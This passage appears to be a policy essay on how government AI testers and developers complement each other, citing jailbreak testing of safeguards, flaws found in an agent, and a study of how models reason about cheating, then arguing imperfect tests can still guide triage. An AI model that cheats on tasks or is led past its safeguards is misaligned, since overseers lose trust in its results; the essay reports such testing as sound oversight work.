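Developers know much more about their own models than government testers do, because they have the training data, earlier versions and records of what customers do. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched its records, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. A government tester could hardly have done that from outside.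 Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes a similar point about the company's experience running AI systems for customers around the world.

Government testers have found faults that developers then fixed, such as the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and this is the best evidence that the two kinds of knowledge work well together. OpenAI says the Center had to combine several weaknesses, using methods from both ordinary computer security and machine learning. The Center's testers also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. A benchmark of fixed questions would probably have missed a problem like this.

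The British and American institutes also tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, and Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen the filters. These accounts come from companies that want to advertise the partnerships and are unlikely to publicize findings they ignored. Still, both companies admitted that outsiders had found serious weaknesses in their products.

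Repeated testing can show progress even when every system fails. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025), UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to hours between generations of models. A determined group with skilled hackers might still get through, but many less patient people would give up.

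### Decisions that imperfect tests can improve

Tests can't justify calling a model safe, even if every country uses the same method. But one working demonstration is enough to show a developer that an attacker can take over its agent, and the developer should then repair the flaw, with or without a common standard. Some critics are therefore only partly right when they say, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports, that testing methods which differ between countries can't justify calling a model safe or unsafe.

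Tests can also help officials decide which models to examine closely. Suppose that six of 60 new models are dangerous, and that a quick test flags four of those six along with five of the 54 harmless ones. The test misses a third of the dangerous models, and more than half of its warnings are false. But if officials have time to examine only nine models closely, they will find four dangerous ones by choosing those the test flagged, compared with about one if they choose at random.

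Weak evidence can be enough for other decisions because a mistake does little harm. A developer can add a filter for a month while it investigates a suspicious score, or release an agent to a few hundred customers before opening it to everyone. A hospital can repair its software sooner when a test shows that a free model can write attacks, even if nobody knows how often the attacks work. Testers can also use an early result to decide how tightly to contain the next test.

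The more serious worry is that buyers will take a clean result as approval and skip their own checks. In the example, two of the 51 models that the quick test didn't flag are dangerous. Officials should therefore say which failure rates a clean result rules out. A test with no failures in 1,000 trials sounds much less reassuring when buyers are told that the same result is compatible with perhaps 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.
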